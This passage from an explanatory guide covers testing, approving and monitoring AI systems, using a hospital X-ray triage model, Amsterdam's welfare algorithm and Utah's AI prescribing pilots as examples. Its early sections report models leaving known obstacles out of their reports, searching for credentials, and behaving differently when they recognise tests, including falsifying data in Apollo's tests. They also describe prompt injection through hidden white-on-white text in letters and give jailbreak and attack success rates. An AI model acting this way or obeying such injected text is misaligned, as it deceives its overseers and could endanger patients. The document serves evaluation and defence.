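An overall improvement can also hide a decline in one respect. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff. Automatic flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 with the older model to 34 with the newer one, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI found declines in its resistance to jailbreaks, inputs designed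 to get round a model's refusals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these among the system card's main findings. For a hospital, an unreported obstacle could be a page of the letter that the model could not read.

A supplier may change the filters that check inputs and outputs, or the safeguards built into the model's responses, even if the deployer has fixed the model version. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant without the input and output filters that rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated variants a week later, one of which refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so an ordinary customer would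 have noticed no difference on this test. A deployer should ask the supplier whether a dated version also keeps the filters unchanged, and how long that version will remain available.

The group has to retest whenever the supplier changes the model or the group changes its instructions, tools or settings. It should first find out how much the results vary without any change. If every letter passes independently in 90% of runs, two runs of the same version will disagree on

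2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

or 18% of the letters, which is 36 of the 200. A new version that changed 36 results might therefore have changed nothing. Single-run scores would have a standard deviation of about four letters, so a drop from 180 to 174 between single runs means little. The same drop between two averages of five runs would be a good reason to investigate.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional document-based audits can't keep up with such systems. They propose turning each check into a test that software can run repeatedly, and demonstrate the idea on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. This suits the hospital's narrow task, where a program can repeat and score all 1,000 runs. It suits open-ended tasks less well, because a person still has to judge whether the answers are good.

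### Testing the system with its instructions and tools

The same model can behave very differently inside another system. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for permission. The policy is the default for its users. The table gives the share of tests with a harmful outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
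|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaving the system | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A deployer that left out the policy would get much worse results from GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's users do. The policy made little difference overall for GPT-6 Astra and did not reduce data leaks. The hospital group should therefore test its system exactly as staff will use it, including the program that turns a scanned letter into text.

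### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model processes. A language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating a sentence in the letter as an instruction. Someone could use white text on a white background to add an instruction to record an earlier collapsed lung. A secretary would not see it, but the program that extracts the text would pass it to the model.

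Models have become better at resisting such attacks. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of queries in which the model held out rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.9979^1,000 = 0.88

or 88%. The company Gray Swan ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks on systems that write code or use tools and computers. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 8.5% could mean that every scenario is slightly vulnerable or that a few fail almost every time, so a deployer needs results for its own kind of task.

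Since no model resists every attack, the damage depends mainly on what the system has permission to do:

| Permission | What hidden instructions could cause | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in worklist fields | False facts about the patient | Allow only fixed answers and show the letter beside them |
| Read other patients' records | Their data appear in the output | Give access only to the current letter |
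| Send email or open web pages | Patient data reach an outsider | Block all connections except the one to the supplier |
| Change or delete records | Lost or false records | Give read-only access |
| Order tests or treatment | Harm to the patient | Require a doctor's confirmation |

Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because hidden text can override a written instruction to the model but cannot give the system access it does not have. Data theft requires both access to private data and a way to send it out, so removing either prevents the theft.

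The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission rules for AI agents as the third most important priority for AI security. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but such rules follow a long-standing principle in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs.

These limits still allow a false "no". The group can reduce the harm by letting the fields move an X-ray up the reading order but never down. To measure the remaining risk, it can hide instructions in copies of its test letters, try many wordings and positions, and count how often a field changes.

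### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if the input looks like a test. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes during them. Volkswagen's engineers built that in deliberately, but a language model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Testers check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more of these signs than for GPT-6 Astra. He expects later versions to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course.

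Recognising that it is being tested can improve a model's results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion among researchers, a speaker describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased after thoughts about being tested were removed from a model's written reasoning. Recognition can also make results look worse, because a model may act carelessly if it treats the situation as a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI suggests treating tests that a model recognises much like tests whose questions were in the training data.

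A simple calculation shows how much visible recognition could matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If r is the measured rate of misbehaviour and a is the share of runs with recognition, the rate in use is

r / (1 − a)

In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it recognised half of the runs as tests and falsified nothing in those, the rate in the other half would be 0.34%, still far below the 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Visible recognition therefore could not explain the difference. But a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and then nobody knows what share of the runs it recognised. Apollo concluded that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence either way, partly because so many runs showed recognition and partly because it had only three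 days for testing.

In experiments on ten models, Anthropic found that rewriting test scenarios to be more plausible made the models less likely to recognize them as tests. OpenAI's reruns of past programming tasks were also realistic, but GPT-6 Astra still showed signs of recognizing the test in 9.6% of them.

The model is less likely to detect the hospital group's tests, because the test letters are real and reach it through the same software as any other letter. The group should remove any signs of a test, such as file names containing "test" or patients who are all called "Patient A". It could also mix the test letters into ordinary traffic, as long as their results stay off the real worklist. Attack tests are harder to disguise, since a letter with hidden instructions looks suspicious whether or not it is a test. The group should therefore rely on the limits on the system's permissions,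 which work whether or not the model detects a test.

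## Approving the evaluation results

The X-ray model has passed its overall sensitivity test but has not shown the required sensitivity on portable scanners. Further analysis of the same 300 cases cannot settle whether the hospital group should use the model, so somebody has to decide.

Guides to data projects have long treated approval as separate from testing. In *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), the data mining engineer first ranks the models by technical qualities such as accuracy. Business analysts and domain experts discuss the results later, and only models that meet the business criteria become "approved models". *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) adds an economic criterion. In its example, manual quality inspection in a factory has a failure rate of 3%. A model could fail less often than the inspectors and still cost more per part.

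Both guides leave open who should have the final say. In CRISP-DM, a model is approved once it meets the criteria, and "the project" then decides whether to deploy it. In CRISP-ML(Q), domain experts and machine learning experts decide together, and they can also return to an earlier phase or stop the project. Either way, the people deciding may be the ones who built the model. Studer and colleagues state that they did not design CRISP-ML(Q) for safety-critical systems, so a hospital needs a stricter process.

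### The procedure

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) proposes a stricter process for the US Defense Department. Before starting the assessment, developers specify the types of evidence they need and the methods for review and acceptance. Review and acceptance are separate steps. Developers keep improving the system until the responsible people accept it or the project ends.

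Before the evaluation, the hospital group has to set the thresholds and settle who decides and what happens if the model meets some requirements but not others. CRISP-DM adds that if a criterion is subjective, such as whether the flags are useful, the project should name the person who will judge it. If the group chose that person after seeing the results, it could pick someone likely to approve.

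The evaluation team then writes a report that begins with the failures. The model missed 18 of the 300 collapsed lungs, and 12 of those were on portable X-rays, which made up only 30% of the cases. Radiologists should look at all 18 images, because they may recognise a pattern that is not visible in the percentages. The report should also list the conditions that the team did not test. If the team marked a requirement as "not applicable", the VDA expects a documented reason.

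People who did not build the system review this report and some of the underlying evidence. CRISP-DM also includes a review of the whole project at this point, to check, for example, whether the team used only data that it is allowed to use and that will still be available later. A legal problem with the training data is expensive to fix this late, but it would be even more expensive to fix after release.

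The approver should be someone who can refuse approval and who will answer for the consequences. For the X-ray model, this could be the hospital group's medical director. The provider's head of development would be a poor choice, since that person is responsible for the two sensitivity claims and wants the sale.

Finally, the decision-maker signs a record that identifies the tested version, the permitted use, the conditions, the residual risks and any objections. The record also needs an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping the system in use rather than letting it continue by default. Kapusta and colleagues likewise make acceptance depend on the system staying within its scope, remaining effective and posing only acceptable risks.

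Conditions on an approval need a means of enforcement. If the group approves the model only for fixed scanners, software should check the scanner type in each image file, because staff on a busy shift cannot be relied on to remember the restriction. The Australian Government's technical standard requires agencies to test a system with a range of users in realistic settings, check its readiness and release it in phases, but it only recommends a mechanism for returning to the last stable version. The hospital group should require that mechanism, since a phased release helps little if nobody can reverse it.

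### Who takes part, and who can say no

Several kinds of people know something relevant to the decision, but few of them can judge all of it.

| Participant | What they can judge | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, the manager responsible for using the system | Whether the benefit justifies the cost and effort | Proposes approval |
| Users, such as radiologists | Whether they can work with the flags on a busy shift | Consultation |
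| Independent validators | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Can have a claim recorded as not shown |
| Security and data protection staff | Whether the system has serious weaknesses or breaks the law | Can block release until someone fixes the problem |
| Customers | Whether the system suits their own setting | Can refuse to use it |
| Affected people, such as patients | Which harms matter most, and whether the use is acceptable at all | Consultation with a written reply |

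Consultation obliges the decision-maker to listen and, if the organisation takes it seriously, to answer in writing. If someone has a veto, the system cannot go ahead without their agreement. The organisation has to say in advance which it is offering, because people who believe they have a veto will feel deceived when the project continues over their objections.

A veto makes most sense where someone has expertise in a specific question and is responsible for it. A security officer should be able to block the release over an open internet connection, but not over the false alarm rate. Such powers must come from the hospital group's own rules. The GDPR, for instance, gives a data protection officer the task of advising and monitoring but no veto, and the organisation remains responsible for what it does.

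It is harder to say whether affected people should have a veto. They bear the harm, and a decision-maker who does not may accept risks too easily. But a few representatives cannot speak for every patient, and their veto could deprive others of a useful system. A reasonable compromise is to consult affected people before development starts, when the organisation can still drop the project with little loss, and to publish the reasons if it overrules them.

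Customers have a stronger position because they can refuse the deal. Where necessary, the VDA wants companies to agree early with the customer on the use of an AI system, including how they will monitor and update it. At release, it also asks whether responsibility for the system has passed to the customer. For the X-ray model, the customer is the hospital group, which should know exactly what it is taking over when it signs.

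### When a requirement is not met

Under the VDA's rule, an unmet requirement does not automatically lead to rejection. The company must assess the remaining risk and then either reduce it or accept it, with documented reasons. The company using the system sets its own approval procedure, and the VDA recommends involving the relevant stakeholders according to the project's risk class.

This flexibility is justified because the VDA's checklist ranges from the reproducibility of training to cybersecurity, and it would be unreasonable to reject a useful inspection camera over one incomplete document. A rigid rule would also tempt teams to set low thresholds or declare awkward requirements "not applicable". Rejection has consequences too, since the company keeps using whatever the system was meant to replace.

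Managers may accept risks too readily because signing off on a risk is much easier than spending months reducing it. A manager under pressure to release will usually find a reason why a failure is tolerable, particularly if someone else would suffer the harm. If this happens often enough, the requirements no longer constrain anyone.

The group can keep most of the benefit by deciding in advance which requirements the decision-maker may waive. These could include the requirement for a user guide, but not a minimum performance requirement, which by definition cannot be waived. The decision-maker can still narrow the application domain to the part where the evidence is good enough.

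Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows some risk to remain. Providers of high-risk systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. They then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. After that, the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be judged acceptable. The second condition matters because small risks add up. Ten independent hazards that each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year have a combined chance of

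1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

or almost 10%. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. But it does not define "acceptable", and it does not require the person who judges the risk to be independent of the development team.

US bank regulators addressed the second problem in their 2011 guidance on model risk, which they have since replaced. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the competence to find faults, incentives that do not penalize them for doing so, and enough influence for others to act on what they find. A skilled junior statistician whose bonus depends on the release date has the competence but lacks the incentives and influence.

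The two approaches complement each other. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 9 by having its own sales director judge the remaining risk acceptable, and a bank could have experts challenge a model but still accept too much risk. The hospital group should ask both whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether someone capable of disagreeing has reviewed that judgement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

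Amsterdam's city government followed much of this procedure and still developed a model it could not defend. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and its developers left out gender, nationality and age.

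According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the project.

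The first bias test went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
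| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure, although the model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last one. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

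The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, depending on the applicant's nationality and the outcome of the investigation. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. They did not try to correct other gaps. The city had not checked parents as a group, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between them and other applicants had grown.

Before the pilot, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing applications. In 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

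Accounts disagree on how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports relied on analyses that the city ran for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly. It therefore remains unclear how well the model performed, but both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination.

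One weakness was visible before the pilot, and an independent validator could have raised it then. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this made the model's threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias reversed.

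The project team wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed the following April. By then, the city government had repealed the rules that established the Participation Council, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

Stopping was defensible, and the small pilot limited the number of people affected. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". That criterion was less defensible, because no sample can provide certainty. If the city had instead set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, it could have calculated how many applications it needed and known what another 12 months could achieve.

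The alderman's decision also returned the work to caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found their screening to be biased. An approval meeting should always compare using the system with what will happen without it.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council first saw the plan in autumn 2021, about two years after work had started, and city councillors heard of it only in the month the pilot was due to start. People who objected to the whole idea could therefore object only after the city had invested heavily in it.

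### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah authorised a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), so the permission expires unless the state renews it.

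Loosening supervision as evidence accumulates is more sensible than making a single decision based on test data. But if doctors find no errors among the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. Each stage should also have a pass mark, since otherwise a system that makes ten mistakes in the first 100 patients would advance just like one that makes none. The second stage carries more risk than the first because a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the doctor notices, though the short list of treatments limits the damage.

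In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, and the checks are counted separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system may act alone, and about 10% afterwards. Counting by class helps doctors catch an error that affects only one kind of drug. Without it, if 5% of Nolla's patients need a particular cream, doctors will see only about five such prescriptions in the first stage.

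Utah also gives a veto to the agency that regulates the profession, since the state's AI office cannot relax a rule without working with it, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The medical licensing board is only consulted. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. In a reply dated the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce thanked them for their expertise and addressed their points. The state authorised Nolla's pilot six months later.

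Utah's agreements with companies lift a legal barrier for a limited time so that the state can collect evidence. Headlines described this as Utah approving the AI, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that such agreements neither endorse nor approve a company's technology. A clinic that wanted to use one of these systems would still have to make its own decision.

### The decision on the X-ray model

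Suppose that the X-ray model has met all its requirements except the one for portable scanners, a sensitivity above 0.85.

The hospital group could reject the model, which is the simplest option and exposes no patient to the model's mistakes. However, fixed scanners produce about seven of the ten daily cases, and the model would flag almost all of those. Rejecting it would leave these patients waiting as long as they do now, because of a weakness that does not affect them.

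If the medical director instead wants to accept the risk and use the model on every scanner, the group should not waive its requirement, because it called 0.85 a minimum before it saw the results. The model could find most portable cases early instead of none, since it found 87% of such cases early in the test. But unflagged patients would move back in the queue. If the true sensitivity is only 0.79, the lower bound from the test, this would happen to about 230 patients a year on portable scanners alone.

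The evidence for approving the model only for fixed scanners is much stronger. The model flagged 204 of 210 cases on these scanners. If its true sensitivity were 0.90, a result that good would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The group needs stronger evidence than usual because it chose the narrower domain after seeing the results. The model would pass even if repeated X-rays of the same patients halved the effective number of cases.

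Under this restriction, though, moving flagged images from fixed scanners to the top of the list pushes down every image from a portable scanner, so the patients whom the group wanted to protect wait longer. The group can prevent this by letting flagged images overtake only other images from fixed scanners, so that images from portable scanners keep their places.

More testing on portable scanners is worthwhile, but the other patients need not wait for it. The model can score portable images without showing the scores to anyone or changing the list. Because this would be a second attempt at the same requirement, the group should fix the number of cases in advance and use a stricter significance level, such as 2.5% instead of 5%. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, the model would then need about 360 cases for an 80% chance of passing, and collecting them would take around four months. If it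 is 0.87, the model will probably fail, and the provider would do better to improve it before the test.

The best decision is therefore to approve the model for fixed scanners and continue testing it on portable ones. The record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted with restrictions |
| Permitted use | Ordering chest X-rays of adults from fixed scanners, using the tested version only |
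| Not approved | Portable scanners, because the required sensitivity has not been shown |
| Conditions | Software blocks flags on portable images, and flagged images overtake only those from fixed scanners |
| Accepted residual risk | About one missed case every five days, and possibly one every two or three |
| Further testing | 360 portable cases, scored in the background |
| Objections | Each objection, with the medical director's reply |
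| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model or the scanners change |
| Signature | Medical director, with the date |

The six months leave time to finish the portable test before the renewal. If the model passes, the medical director can extend the approval to portable scanners in a new record. If nobody renews the approval, the worklist returns to its usual reading order.

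## Continuous monitoring after release

The medical director approved the X-ray model for six months, based on test images from the past year. Monitoring must check whether that evidence still applies to the model in use. Schweighofer and colleagues list missing controls for drift, meaning changes in the data over time, among the common problems in their audits.

Hospitals can use a weak model for a long time without noticing. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of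 stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

This may not have been decay, since nobody had shown that the model ever worked well at Michigan. Staff who checked only that alerts kept arriving would have missed the problem. The timing of the predictions matters too. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied the same model at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when predictions made after doctors had already recognised the problem were excluded. Monitoring should therefore count only predictions that come early enough to help.

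Model quality often declines over time, but the size of the decline is hard to measure. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of the model-dataset combinations. These were experiments on stored data, and some declines may be too small to matter, so the figure is not the share of deployed models that fail, although it is sometimes quoted that way.

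### What can change

Changes in the data come in two main kinds. If x is an input and y the right answer, the data follow

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A change in P(x) means that the system receives different inputs. A change in P(y | x), often called concept drift, means that the same input now has a different right answer. Users, attackers and the surrounding software can change as well, and each change leaves different traces:

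| What changes | Example | What the records may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The hospital buys more portable scanners | A higher share of portable images, and different scores |
| Right answers | A new guideline counts smaller collapses | The same inputs and flags, but more missed cases once labels arrive |
| Users | Radiologists start ignoring flags | Flagged images wait longer before anyone opens them |
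| Attackers | Someone alters a few chosen images | Files that don't match the scanner's original, and often nothing unusual in the averages |
| Surrounding software | An update makes all images slightly darker | A jump in brightness and flags on the day of the update |

When monitoring shows a change, its date is often the best clue to the cause. The hospital group should therefore keep a dated log of software updates, new equipment, staffing changes, new guidelines and any model updates from outside suppliers. Without this log, an analyst who sees flags double on 3 March has to guess what else changed that day.

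### Measuring drift in the inputs

The population stability index, which banks have long used for credit scores, compares the shares of different classes of input then and now:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the expected share of class i and a_i its actual share. If portable scanners go from 30% of the hospital's images to 50%, the index is

0.2 × ln(0.5/0.3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.17

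By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large change. The index is easy to calculate and needs no labels. But these thresholds don't reflect how much harm a change does, and the index ignores sample size. With ten classes and only 100 new images, chance alone produces a value of about 0.09.

The index also gives no indication of whether a change is good or bad. In the evaluation, the model's sensitivity was 0.97 on fixed scanners and 0.87 on portable ones. If it stays the same on each type, the expected overall sensitivity depends on the mix:

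| Share of portable images | Index | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 30% (as tested) | 0 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 1.12 | 0.89 |

An index of 0.17 can accompany either an improvement or a decline. The model would first fall below the requirement of 0.90 at about 70% portable images, and at 80% it does not meet the requirement. The group could therefore set its limit at, say, 60% portable images instead of relying on the rule of thumb.

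Under the current approval, the model scores portable images only in the background, so the new mix would not put patients at the back of the queue. But if half the images were portable, the flags could help with only 50% of X-rays instead of 70%.

A two-sample test asks whether chance could explain a difference between old and new data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as an image's brightness or the model's score. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

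D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of images with a value of at most x. At the 5% level, the difference is significant if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)), where n and m are the numbers of old and new images. With the 15,000 test images as the old set, the limit is 0.06 for one day of 500 new images and about 0.01 for a year of them.

The test takes account of sample size and doesn't require classes, but with a year's data it will detect differences far too small to affect a patient. It also handles only one number at a time, and an image has thousands of pixels. One solution is to train a second model to distinguish old images from new ones. If it can do so on images that were not used to train it, something has changed, and the images it classifies most confidently can help a radiologist see what is different.

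Both methods need a fixed reference, such as the images from the evaluation. If the group instead compared each month with the previous one, it would never notice the share of portable images rising steadily from 30% to 50% over ten months. At two percentage points a month, the first month's index would be only 0.002.

Input monitoring can also miss a serious decline. Suppose a new guideline counts two small collapses a day that radiologists used to call normal, and the model already flags one in five of them. The model now finds 9.8 of 12 cases a day instead of 9.4 of 10, so its sensitivity drops from 0.94 to 0.82 even though the images, the scores and the number of flags have not changed.

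Inputs can also change while performance stays steady. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a natural experiment. They concluded that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect drift, and that detection depends heavily on sample size. An organisation needs to monitor both inputs and performance, because input monitors give early warning but only labels can confirm that performance has fallen.

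### Control charts and false alarms

A control chart plots a number over time and raises an alarm when it leaves a band around its expected value. At the limits set in its requirements, the X-ray model flags about 58 images a day, 49 of them by mistake. This count includes the hidden flags on portable images. The usual band is three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side:

58 ± 3 × √(500 × 0.116 × 0.884) ≈ 58 ± 21.5

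This gives a band of about 37 to 80. The chart is easy to read, works from the first day, and will quickly reveal a fault that doubles the false alarms. However, a fixed band is suitable only if every day is alike, so if the hospital takes fewer X-rays at weekends, the group should plot the share of images flagged and widen the band on quiet days.

However, the chart barely detects missed cases. If the model suddenly missed every collapsed lung, it would still flag about 49 healthy patients a day, well inside the band. Random variation would take the count below 37 on only about 3% of days, so the alarm might take a month to go off.

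A cumulative sum chart detects smaller changes by adding them up. To look for a fall in flags, the group could calculate each day

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + 58 − x_t − 4.5)

where x_t is the number of flags that day and S starts at zero. The 4.5 keeps ordinary variation from building up. With an alarm at S = 36, a fall from 58 flags to 49 would take about eight days to detect. Even then the group would not know whether the model was missing cases or raising fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

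Each additional monitor brings more false alarms. By chance, a normally distributed value leaves a three-sigma band on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. With 20 independent monitors, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.9973^20 = 0.053

which means one about every 19 days. People who spend every third week investigating nothing will soon stop investigating. Widening each band to 3.8 sigma would bring the total back to about one a year, but the monitors would then miss more real changes. It is usually better to have a few monitors tied to specific harms, and to record the rest for later investigation without an alarm.

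### Measuring performance on late labels

The most direct way to monitor the model is to compare its flags with the correct answers once these become available. The hospital can do this because radiologists already read every X-ray, whether or not the model flags it. Their reports provide about ten new positive cases a day.

Suppose that sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Over five days, the model would flag 40 of 50 cases on average. If its sensitivity were still 0.90, it would flag 40 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so such a result would be enough to reject 0.90 at the 5% level. But a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags more than 40 almost half the time, and the test would then miss the fall. Testing each new block of 50 cases would detect the fall after about nine days on average.

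This rule rarely raises false alarms. A model whose true sensitivity is 0.94 would miss ten or more of 50 cases about once in 20 years. If its sensitivity were exactly 0.90, this would happen almost twice a year.

Many organisations wait much longer for labels. A bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. If the hospital had to wait 30 days for each diagnosis, a fall in sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.80 would cause about 42 extra missed cases before the first relevant label arrived.

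Sometimes labels exist only for flagged cases, as when investigators visit only the people a fraud model selects. The organisation then learns how many flags were wrong but nothing about what the model missed. It can investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, though finding misses this way is slow when they are rare. If radiologists read only flagged X-rays and a random 50 of the roughly 440 unflagged ones each day, they would find a missed collapse about once every two weeks.

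While waiting for labels, the group can estimate sensitivity from the model's own scores. If the scores are well calibrated, then

estimated sensitivity = sum of scores of flagged images / sum of all scores

The estimate can respond to a change in the mix of images within hours. However, its accuracy depends on the calibration of the scores, and a new guideline would break that calibration without changing the scores. The estimate is therefore useful as an early warning but cannot replace labels.

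Labels can also drift. If radiologists who see the flags begin to agree with them, measured sensitivity rises even though the model has not improved. The group can detect this with the random sample it needs for retraining anyway, which someone labels without seeing the flags.

### Monitoring the five properties

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems. The result, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples here apply them to the X-ray model:

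| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Sensitivity on new labels |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Time from scan to score |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How soon radiologists open flagged images |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Altered files and unusual access |
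| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Use outside the approved scanners |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Waiting times for all patients |

The categories are useful for finding gaps. Many teams would monitor the first two and forget the third, even though flagging a problem doesn't help if people ignore the flag. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the literature, so researchers may have neglected them. Rao and colleagues mainly documented difficulties and opinions, focusing on generative AI, and did not test which methods work. Participants disagreed about basic matters such as who should monitor, how often, and what should trigger a new evaluation.

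The list has no category for fairness or privacy, so an organisation that uses it has to add them. For fairness, it should track sensitivity for each patient group it chose in the requirements. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect in small groups. In a group with one case a day, it would take 100 days of labels to have an 87% chance of detecting a fall to 0.80.

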